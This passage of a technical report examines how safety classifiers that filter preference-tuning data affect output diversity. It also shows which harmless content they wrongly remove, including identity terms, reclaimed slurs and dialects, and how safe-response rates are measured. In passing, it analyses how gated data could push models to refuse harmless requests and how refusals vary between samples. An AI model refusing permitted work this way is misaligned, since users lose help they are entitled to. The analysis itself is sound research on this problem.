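For a single prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model produces response $y$, and let $a$ be the acceptance rate, here the total probability of all the responses that the classifier labels safe. If the gate drops the unsafe responses and the developer keeps sampling to replace them, the accepted responses follow a new distribution:

$$q(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/a & \text{if } y \text{ is labelled safe} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

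Filtering multiplies the probability of every safe response by the same factor, $1/a$, so the relative odds of any two safe responses don't change. If a golem was a tenth as likely as a child-spirit before filtering, it still is afterwards.

The standard measure of how far $q$ has moved from $p$ is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. That ratio is $1/a$ for every surviving response, so

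$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} = -\log a$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence between the original and filtered distributions is 0.22 for a gate that accepts 80% of responses, 0.69 for one that accepts half, and 3.0 for one that accepts 5%. It depends only on the share of responses the gate removes, so it can't show whether variety rose or fell.

Entropy can. It is $H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, and it is high when the probability is spread over many responses. Its exponential, $e^H$, is an effective number of responses, which equals n when there are n equally likely ones. The entropy of the original distribution splits into three parts:

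$$H(\text{all}) = h(a) + a\,H(\text{safe}) + (1-a)\,H(\text{unsafe})$$

where $h(a) = -a\log a - (1-a)\log(1-a)$ is the uncertainty about whether a response will be safe. The other two terms are the variety within the safe and the unsafe responses, weighted by how common each group is. After filtering, only $H(\text{safe})$ is left.

Filtering out unsafe responses can lower or raise the variety of responses, as two invented prompts show. The first prompt has ten equally likely responses, two of them unsafe, and filtering lowers the variety. The second has one unsafe response with probability 0.5 and five safe ones with probability 0.1 each, and filtering raises it.

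| | Ten equal responses, two unsafe | One common unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Possible responses, before and after | 10 → 8 | 6 → 5 |
| Effective number, before and after | 10 → 8 | 4.5 → 5 |
| Average distinct_10, before and after | 6.5 → 5.9 | 4.3 → 4.5 |

When the common response is unsafe, the filter changes the distribution of responses much more, yet it makes the distribution more varied. The number of possible responses still falls because the filter removes some of them.

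Rearranging the entropy formula gives the exact condition for a rise:

$$H(\text{safe}) - H(\text{unsafe}) > \frac{h(a)}{1-a}$$

For filtering to increase variety at an acceptance rate of 0.5, the effective number of safe responses must be more than 4 times that of unsafe ones. The ratio must be more than 12 at an acceptance rate of 0.8, and about 26 at 0.9. A filter that removes only a few responses will therefore usually reduce variety, unless the unsafe responses are nearly all the same.

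These figures assume that the developer replaces the rejected responses. If the developer instead draws ten candidates once and discards the unsafe ones, the pool shrinks. For the prompt with one common unsafe response, about five candidates remain on average, and the number of different answers falls from 4.3 to 3.3, even though the filtered distribution is more varied.

The calculation also describes the training data, not the trained model. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses would pull a model towards $q$, but the ideal solution of DPO on pairs of safe responses would equal $q$ only if every safe response had the same reward and every unsafe response had an infinite penalty.

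### What an average acceptance rate hides

Developers often give one acceptance rate for a whole dataset, but a gate acts on each prompt separately. Suppose a developer draws 32 responses to each of 100 prompts, and the gate accepts 3,080 of the 3,200, or 96%. Each prompt might lose about one response, or 96 prompts might keep all 32 while the other four keep only two each.

In the uneven case, each of those four prompts can supply only one preference pair, and losing one more response would remove it from the training set. The average KL divergence over the 100 prompts is also about three times as high, at 0.11 instead of 0.04. If the four prompts all ask for crime fiction, the gate has nearly removed that kind of writing from the data. Some prompts may lose many responses only because the classifier misjudges harmless text, as the next section discusses. A developer can reveal the problem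 by publishing the spread of acceptance rates across prompts and the number of prompts that kept fewer than two responses.

An average can also hide which model the rejected responses came from. Samuel and colleagues drew responses equally from the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. If a gate removed 41% of the base model's responses and 4% of the instruct model's, in line with their HarmBench results, the base model's share of the pool would fall from 50% to 38%. The base model's responses are usually more varied, so the pool would lose variety even if the classifier made no mistakes. The shift should be much smaller on ordinary prompts. The section on that pipeline gives its actual acceptance rates.

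### How much variety models lose in training

Several research groups have measured how output diversity changes from one training stage to the next. None of them compared training with and without a safety gate, so their results show the total loss of diversity but not how much of it, if any, a gate caused.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Olmo 3 at every training stage. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

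| Task | Training line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| | Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Stories | Think | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| | Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| Conversations on contested topics | Think | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| | Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |
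| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | Think | −70 | −8 | +11 | 33% |
| | Instruct | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |

The average for DPO in the Instruct line overstates its effect on creative writing. That average comes largely from summaries, code and mathematics, where DPO removed up to 63 points. On stories, DPO removed only 9 points in the Instruct line and 6 in the Think line, far less than supervised fine-tuning did. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little effect on Think because there was little variety left to remove.

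Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity on average, but the quality of their open-ended work improved little. An automatic judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% of the time for the finished Think and Instruct models.

Liu blames DPO for most of the collapse. The evidence is a comparison of three stages of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, on 200 TruthfulQA questions. With ten short answers to each question, grouped by wording, the results were:

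| Stage | Average number of groups | Questions with only one group |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.28 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| DPO | 8.01 | 4.0% |

The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 after supervised fine-tuning and by about the same amount again after DPO. The evidence against DPO in particular is the rise in questions with only one group, from three to eight out of 200. Liu also tested Tulu 3, another open model. Its average fell from 9.46 groups in the base model to 9.02 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning. Liu concludes that the effect depends on the training recipe, which seems better supported than a general claim about DPO.

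A third explanation is that responses become similar even earlier, by the end of supervised fine-tuning. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, using two sizes of each model. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 for most requests. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly, and the requests with the most similar responses after one stage mostly still had the most similar responses after the next.

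This comparison left out base models because they don't reliably follow instructions, so Fortier and colleagues tested them separately by having them complete metaphors about time, doubt, hope, language and nostalgia. With a plain opening, the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same text, it compared time to a river in 87% of cases. The base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 instead compared it to a thief, in 85% and 76% of cases.

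They then fine-tuned the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. It developed a favourite image for four of the five topics, although none of those images had been in the training data. Adding one metaphor that used the model's favourite image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one food metaphor, such as comparing time to a sandwich, had no such effect. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify a model's habits but not introduce new ones. This conclusion is too strong, because five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor did teach the model to use it.

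These explanations conflict less than they seem. Liu counted differences in wording on questions that often have a correct answer, while the other two groups measured differences in meaning, mostly on a wider range of tasks. The metaphor results also suggest that the variety of a base model's responses depends heavily on the prompt. Some of Think's 62% loss may therefore come from the change from continuing text to answering as an assistant, rather than from anything specific in the training data.

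But the data must matter too. The Instruct line continued from the fine-tuned Think model, and training on broader data restored a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. This would be hard to explain if pretraining had already determined how varied the responses would be.

For a gate on preference data, when the model loses variety matters more than why. In Olmo 3 and Zephyr, much of the loss came before DPO, and DPO added only a small part of the loss on stories, so a gate at that stage acts on a model that has already lost much of its variety. A gate on the supervised fine-tuning data might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test one. The sandwich result also suggests that removing a single unusual response may have little effect, but removing every example of an unusual kind could have more.

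### Fewer unsafe answers or narrower safe ones

A model's diversity can fall for a good reason, such as when it used to give varied wrong answers to a sum and now gives the right one every time. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real narrowing of responses on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the mean embedding distance among all 16 responses, and then among only the correct ones. If diversity falls as much among the correct responses as among all responses, the model has narrowed its range of responses, whereas if it falls only among all responses, the model has mostly stopped making varied mistakes.

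The share of the fall in variety that came from narrowing among correct answers depended on the task. It was less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. The method is less reliable on hard tasks because it needs at least two correct responses to a problem. The base model solved few of the programming problems, so its variety score for correct answers comes from a small and probably easier subset of them.

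One can adapt this method to safety by replacing "correct" with "safe". This is an adaptation, not something Karouzos and colleagues did, and their tasks did not include a safety test. Let $D_{\text{all}}$ be the mean distance among all responses and $D_{\text{safe}}$ the mean distance among the safe ones. The total loss of diversity is then

$$\underbrace{D_{\text{all}}^{\text{before}} - D_{\text{all}}^{\text{after}}}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{D_{\text{safe}}^{\text{before}} - D_{\text{safe}}^{\text{after}}}_{\text{narrowing among safe answers}} + \underbrace{\text{remainder}}_{\text{removed unsafe answers}}$$

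Suppose that $D_{\text{all}}$ falls from 0.40 to 0.25, and $D_{\text{safe}}$ from 0.34 to 0.25. Of the 0.15 drop in $D_{\text{all}}$, 0.09 comes from safe answers becoming less varied and 0.06 from unsafe answers disappearing. Only the 0.09 is a loss for users who wanted varied safe answers.

The remainder can also be negative. If all the responses in the earlier example with one common unsafe response are unrelated in meaning, two random samples have an expected distance of 0.70 before filtering and 0.80 afterwards, so removing the unsafe response adds 0.10. If the diversity of the safe responses fell by 0.10 at the same time, total diversity would not change, and anyone who measured only the total would miss the fall.

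A developer would have to apply the split to harmful and harmless prompts separately, because most safe answers to a request for bomb-making instructions are refusals, and few people would mind if those refusals were all similar. To learn whether a gate caused the narrowing, the developer would also need two training runs that differed only in the gate.

Another way to measure diversity is to count only valid answers. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines effective semantic diversity as the number of different valid answers divided by the number of samples. Suppose that, in 16 attempts each, a base model produces four valid answers, all different, and a tuned model produces 14 valid answers of six different kinds. The base model's valid answers are more varied, but the tuned model scores higher, at 0.38 against 0.25.

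Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of Llama models on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs. The preference-tuned models' valid programs were less varied, but there were so many more of them that the models' effective diversity was higher. These models also had higher effective diversity on stories, where an automatic judge scored quality and similarity.

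Shypula and colleagues' diversity measure would be useful for safety gates if "valid" were replaced with "safe" and one correction were made. One version of their measure for programs compares answers in pairs and counts a valid and an invalid program as different. Five copies of one working program and five broken ones would score 0.56, while ten copies of the working program would score 0. In a safety test, the same rule would give a model a higher score for mixing in unsafe answers. Their version for stories avoids this by multiplying the difference between two stories by both stories' quality scores.

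### Safety and diversity in the same models

Most research on diversity or safety measures only one of the two. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured both on the same models. They trained a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA-7B further with several methods, using a mixture of general preference data and about 10,800 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Each of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs had one response labeled safe and one labeled unsafe.

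Besides DPO, the methods included PPO, which is reinforcement learning with a reward model, and KTO, which learns from individual responses marked good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model. The researchers measured harmful answers on DataAdvisor, a set of harmful requests on which the starting model did especially badly, with a larger model as the judge. They measured diversity on harmless prompts from two other test sets, with 16 responses per prompt:

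| Model | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor | Embedding distance, AlpacaFarm | Embedding distance, AlpacaEval | N-gram diversity, AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 91.3% | 0.258 | 0.288 | 0.680 |
| DPO | 2.4% | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.702 |
| PPO | 2.0% | 0.264 | 0.302 | 0.696 |
| KTO | 34.3% | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.701 |
| ORPO | 45.8% | 0.260 | 0.308 | 0.710 |

DPO removed nearly all the harmful answers, while embedding distance fell by only 5% on AlpacaFarm and 9% on AlpacaEval, and n-gram diversity rose slightly. Janiak and colleagues write that every method except ORPO reduced embedding diversity, but in their figures PPO raised it on these two test sets and lowered it on two others. KTO reduced diversity the most but left far more harmful answers than DPO or PPO. The safest models were therefore not the least varied, which suggests that safety gains do not always reduce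 variety.

The researchers trained no model on unfiltered safety pairs and none on the general data alone, so the results don't isolate the effect of selecting pairs by their labels. LLaMA-7B is also an old and fairly small model. The comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it misses any variety lost at that stage, which is when Olmo 3 lost most of its variety on stories. Still, the results show that a large gain in safety on harmful requests can come with a small loss of diversity on harmless ones.

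### Whether safety calls for uniform answers

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that researchers value variation differently depending on their aim. Those who work on factual accuracy treat variation as error, and those who work on safety treat it as a weakness, because a model should keep to its limits however a user phrases a request. Uniform answers are a failure in creative writing and brainstorming, and also in representing different cultures, groups and values, where they can erase minorities. Dhingra concludes that training for one aim can damage another, and that gains in safety may reduce creativity or fair representation. The argument is conceptual, and Dhingra reports no experiments.

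One objection is that safety requires answers to be alike only in being harmless. In the entropy formula, a perfectly safe model has an acceptance rate of 1, so its total entropy equals $H(\text{safe})$, which can be arbitrarily large. A model could describe a thousand different monsters without giving a harmful response. In Dhingra's own example, a person with severe chronic pain asks for advice, and the ideal answer offers a range of treatments while giving only safe and accurate information. Any conflict must therefore come from how developers train models and judge safety, not from the aim of safety itself.

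The experimental results also complicate a strong version of the argument. Janiak and colleagues found large safety gains with little loss of variety on harmless prompts. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models can offer a larger number of distinct usable answers, although their measure of quality did not include safety. If Fortier and colleagues are right that much of the uniformity is already latent in base models, safety training can't be its main source.

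The argument is more persuasive for contested questions, where people disagree about what is harmful. If a classifier labels one side's view of drug policy or euthanasia unsafe, the gate removes that view from the training data. A test that counts different safe answers can't detect the loss if it relies on the same classifier.

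## Which harmless responses the classifier removes

A safety classifier misses some harmful responses and wrongly flags some harmless ones. Suppose 200 of a developer's 10,000 candidate responses are harmful, and the classifier misses 20% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,800. It then removes 160 harmful responses and 294 harmless ones, so about 65% of the responses it removes are harmless.

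This classifier labels almost 97% of the candidates correctly. Most of its removals are harmless only because safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1. With the same error rates and 30% of the candidates unsafe, the balance reverses:

| | 2% unsafe | 30% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses removed | 160 | 2,400 |
| Safe responses removed | 294 | 210 |
| Harmless share of removals | 65% | 8% |
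| Unsafe responses left | 40 | 600 |
| Unsafe share of what is left | 0.4% | 8% |

If $u$ is the unsafe share of the candidates, $m$ the share of unsafe responses that the classifier misses and $f$ the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{harmless share of removals} = \frac{f(1-u)}{f(1-u) + (1-m)u}$$

At these error rates, most of the responses the classifier removes are harmless if fewer than 3.6% of the candidates are unsafe. A well-behaved model answering ordinary prompts probably produces a far smaller share of unsafe responses than that, since the instruct version of Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to only 4% of HarmBench's deliberately harmful requests.

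The mistakes matter more under the safe-over-unsafe rule, which uses flagged responses as the rejected half of each pair. If a developer applied this rule to the first set of candidates, about two thirds of the rejected responses in the resulting pairs would be harmless, and DPO would train the model against them. The same mistakes distort any safe-response rate measured with the classifier, and the next section explains how to correct that rate.

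### How errors change the mix of content

Classifiers make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others, so wrongly removing 294 safe responses can change the mix of the data, whereas losing 294 at random would hardly matter. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 safe responses are crime fiction, and the classifier wrongly flags 150 of them (30%) but only 144 of the other 9,300. The overall rate of wrong flags is still 3%, but crime fiction falls from 5.1% of the safe responses to 3.7% of those that remain.

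The both-safe rule drops a pair if the classifier flags either response, so harmless pairs are removed more often than single harmless responses are flagged. If the classifier's errors on the two responses are independent, the rule keeps 49% of the crime-fiction pairs and 97% of the others.

### An audit of filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues examined which groups of people such systems flag most often. They ran seven systems on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four were pretraining filters, which developers use to clean web text before training a model on it: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words and two trained classifiers of toxic or abusive language. The other three, Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, were guardrails, which are safety classifiers for checking a live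 model's inputs and outputs. Developers can also use guardrails to filter preference data, as Arif and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3.

The researchers took 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, found those that mentioned a gender or a region, and compared how often each system flagged them:

| Sentences that mention | Sexual-word list | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
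|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

The rates are high partly because every sentence had already triggered a filter, and partly because the researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. The guardrails flagged only 1.5% to 4.2% of 257,210 sentences that came from the same documents but had triggered no filter.

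A higher flag rate for one group does not prove that the classifier is wrong more often about that group. Some groups may appear more often in pornography or sexual advertising. That could explain much of the Central American result, because the list of sexual words flagged nearly all of those sentences, while one of the toxicity classifiers flagged only 8.1%. Stranisci and colleagues did not measure error rates separately for each group.

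They did have two linguistics undergraduates, a man and a woman, review the flagged text in general. Each judged 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept explains how to scrape rough skin to examine a wart. A filter had flagged it as toxic, and Qwen3Guard had labeled it controversial. The most common reasons for keeping a sentence were that it gave practical information or expressed a political viewpoint.

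These percentages don't estimate how often the systems are wrong in normal use, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The sample therefore probably has too few clearly harmful sentences. The two students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgements. Text worth keeping in a pretraining corpus may still be unsuitable as a chosen response in preference data. For example, the students would have kept an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad" so that sex workers remain visible in the data, but few developers would want an assistant to write one.

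The choice of classifier also affects which content is removed. Stranisci and colleagues measured agreement between filters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard 3 scored 0.34 and 0.30 with them. All three agreed more with the list of sexual words than with any of the other filters, which suggests they partly react to the same vocabulary.

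### Identity words and reclaimed slurs

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, measured error rates against human labels, which the guardrail audit did not do. In 2024 they sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. Two of their four datasets show how much the errors depend on the text. HateXplain has short posts by people, many with explicit slurs, while ToxiGen has machine-written statements in which the hatred is mostly implied.

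| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless statements flagged | ToxiGen: hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective API | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

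(OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen may be a misprint, because the accuracy reported beside it implies about 54%.)

The services flagged many harmless posts that contained offensive words and missed many hateful statements that contained none. These test sets are hard, so error rates should be lower on ordinary responses. But if the candidate responses resembled HateXplain posts and only 2% were hateful, about 96% of the responses OpenAI's service flagged would be harmless.

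Harmless statements about some groups were flagged much more often than average. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

To find out whether identity words themselves caused such errors, Hartmann and colleagues replaced the name of a minority with that of the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was small for some other groups, and words for Latin American people often scored lower than the word "white". The researchers also read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts. Many were neutral descriptions of a group, replies that argued against hate speech, or slurs that members of a group had reclaimed.

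Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to classify because the same word can insult a group or express solidarity within it. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective API on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community labelled each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense. WildGuard flagged all of these and nearly all the derogatory posts, so its output depended on little besides the word. Its developers built it for conversations with chatbots rather than social media posts, which may explain part of the failure. None of the other systems agreed well with the majority either. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and the results were worst for the slur against Black people.

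Low agreement is partly explained by the annotators disagreeing with each other. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had 21 people label these posts. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur. Often the annotators couldn't tell from the text who was speaking or to whom. A preference pair contains even less of this information, because the speaker is a model.

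### Dialect

A classifier can also penalise a way of writing, whatever the subject. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 pretraining corpora. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language.

They counted the documents in C4, a large corpus of web text, before and after its developers removed every page with a word on a blocklist. The corpus shrank by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but the number of documents that an automatic tool labelled as African American Language fell by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. The tool was unreliable, however. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the documents, and many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians'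 names.

The blocklist also changed the mix of dialect features in the text. Leaving out a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. A model trained on the filtered text would therefore learn from fewer examples of the dialect, and those examples would give a distorted picture of it.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators. One of the filters flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than the same requests in standard English. Adding typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount did not have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialect itself rather than to unusual text in general. The penalty varied by dialect and was close to zero for Indian English.

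During preference tuning, a reward model that chooses between the surviving responses can add its own bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of responses in mainstream English and in machine translations into African American Language. On average, the models picked the preferred response 4 percentage points less often in the translated pairs, and all 17 gave higher scores to mainstream English. But the machine translations may have sounded unnatural. On a second set of texts, written and translated by people, only six models favoured the mainstream version.

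Most of that second set came from a collection of texts that had been translated into standard English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) reports that the translators also made many texts more formal and removed swear words. Those changes should have favoured the standard English versions, so they don't explain why most of the reward models preferred the originals. The evidence for a general preference against the dialect is therefore weaker than the first test suggests.

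### A filter's effect on a trained model: DALL·E 2

All these audits tested classifiers, pretraining filters or reward models. None trained a model on gated preference pairs, so we can only infer that the same losses would appear in a preference-tuned model.

The inference is stronger for the safe-over-unsafe and swap rules than for the both-safe rule. The both-safe rule only removes a kind of writing from the preference comparisons, and the model may still be able to produce it, having already learned from a huge amount of text. The other two rules can train the model directly against wrongly flagged responses. This could also contribute to refusals of harmless requests, which a later section covers.

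In an older case, OpenAI did compare models trained with and without a safety filter, although the models generated images and the filter acted on their original training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) described how the company had removed violent and sexual images from DALL·E 2's training set. OpenAI set the classifiers to catch as much as possible, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of those removed did not break the company's content policy.

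To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But it also drew men almost exclusively when asked for a picture of "a ceo". The unfiltered model drew more men than women too, but by a smaller margin.

OpenAI used captions to investigate the cause and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. To explain the difference, OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The imbalance in the original data could skew the filtered data even if the classifiers made no mistakes.

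OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting, which gives some of the remaining images more influence in training. In its example, a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining pictures. Doubling the training loss on each dog picture restores the balance, as if each appeared twice.

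For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set. Each image then received the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{image})}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple, so that it would recognise broad categories but not learn the filter's exact rule. Filtering raises every surviving image's share of the dataset by the same factor, so a classifier that could identify exactly which images had survived would give them all the same weight, and the weighting would have no effect. A simpler classifier can detect that pictures of women in general have become rarer and give the remaining ones more weight.

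After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original levels. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found. However, the word frequencies describe only the training data, and OpenAI published no corresponding figures for the images the models generated. The experiment is good evidence that a safety filter can change how a model represents people, but we can infer little from it about how large the effect would be in a preference-tuned language model.

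### Ways to reduce wrongful removal

A developer can set different thresholds for different topics, requiring a higher risk score before removing text on a topic where the classifier often raises false alarms. Suppose a higher threshold for crime stories lowers the share of the 500 safe ones that are wrongly flagged from 30% to 5%, which keeps 125 more of them. If the candidates also include 20 unsafe crime stories, and the share that the classifier misses rises from 20% to 40%, four more unsafe stories get through. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful those four are.

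Poor thresholds cause some errors. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, Perspective API would score a random hateful ToxiGen statement above a random harmless one about 83% of the time, yet it missed 75% of the hateful ones at the chosen cut-off. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), when the company built that image generator, it loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This left more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women, although the company gave no figures.

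A looser threshold doesn't make a classifier better at telling safe text from unsafe. Chance and Chang added a sentence exempting reclaimed slurs to the written policy of ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google. The average risk score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory posts. The classifier made fewer false alarms but became more likely to miss real abuse.

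**Human review of removals.** Checking only the flagged responses takes much less work than checking all of them. In the example with 2% unsafe responses, reviewers would read 454 of the 10,000 and could restore up to 294 harmless ones, or about two for every three they read. If 30% were unsafe, they would read 2,610 and restore at most 210, or about one in 12. They would not find the unsafe responses that the classifier missed.

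Reviewers also disagree, as the slur and web-text studies found, and reading harmful material can damage their mental health. Hartmann and colleagues warn that reviewers may also trust the classifier too much (automation bias). Hiding the classifier's label and mixing in some responses that it passed should reduce this bias, and would also reveal some harmful responses the classifier missed. The review can have a lasting benefit if the developer retrains the classifier on the corrected labels. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2, and also looked for missed images by searching for close matches to known violent or sexual ones.

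**Reweighting.** Developers could apply OpenAI's method to preference data by scaling up the DPO loss on pairs from categories that the classifier has depleted. In the crime-fiction example, the surviving pairs would need about twice the weight of other pairs. But reweighting can't restore a kind of text if the classifier removes every example of it. The method also compensates for justified removals, so in categories that did contain a lot of harm, it gives more influence to the remaining text, including any unsafe responses that the classifier missed. Large weights on a few examples could make the model memorise them. A high weight acts much like duplication, and OpenAI found that DALL·E 2's predecessors copied images that had many near-duplicates in the training data.

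**Rewriting flagged responses.** A developer can keep a flagged response's prompt and preference pair in the training set by having a model rewrite the response until it passes the classifier. But when few candidates are unsafe, most of the responses rewritten this way will have been harmless already. A rewrite may replace a tense crime scene with a bland one, or dialect with standard English. OpenAI reported a similar problem when ChatGPT automatically expanded users' prompts for DALL·E 3. The expansion could change a prompt's meaning or introduce bias, and it sometimes added people to a scene.

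If one model does all the rewriting, the responses may also become more alike. The acceptance rate would not reflect these changes, since every rewritten response would count as accepted. A developer would have to compare the responses before and after rewriting to find them.

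## How a safe-response rate is defined and what it can show

The safe-response rate is the number of responses that a classifier labels safe, divided by the number it judges. If it labels 980 of 1,000 responses safe, the rate is 98%. The result depends on the prompts and the classifier as well as the model, so a developer who publishes a rate should also state:

- the prompts, and how much weight each group of them has in the average;
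- the number of responses per prompt, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is) and the length limit;
- the classifier, with its version, judging prompt and cut-off;
- the rule for counting refusals, broken or unfinished responses, and responses that received no verdict.

Weighting alone can change a safe-response rate by many percentage points. Suppose a model responds safely to 99% of 900 prompts about hate speech and to 70% of 100 prompts about weapons. Its rate over all the prompts is 96.1%, but the plain average of the two groups' rates is 84.5%. Researchers use both methods. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2025) weights each risk category by its number of prompts, which gives the overall proportion. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos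 and colleagues, 2025) takes the plain average over styles of attack.

Sampling matters because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Using a single response per prompt misclassified 7.6% of the prompts, and the researchers recommend at least three responses for a benchmark and ten or more before deployment. These errors partly cancel out in an average over many prompts, but they matter to a developer who wants to know which prompts are dangerous.

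The judging prompt can matter even more. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* cites a test on 400 HarmBench requests in which changing a single judge model's prompt shifted the measured share of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. The wording still matters even though Alloula and colleagues found that judges are slow to follow a changed policy.

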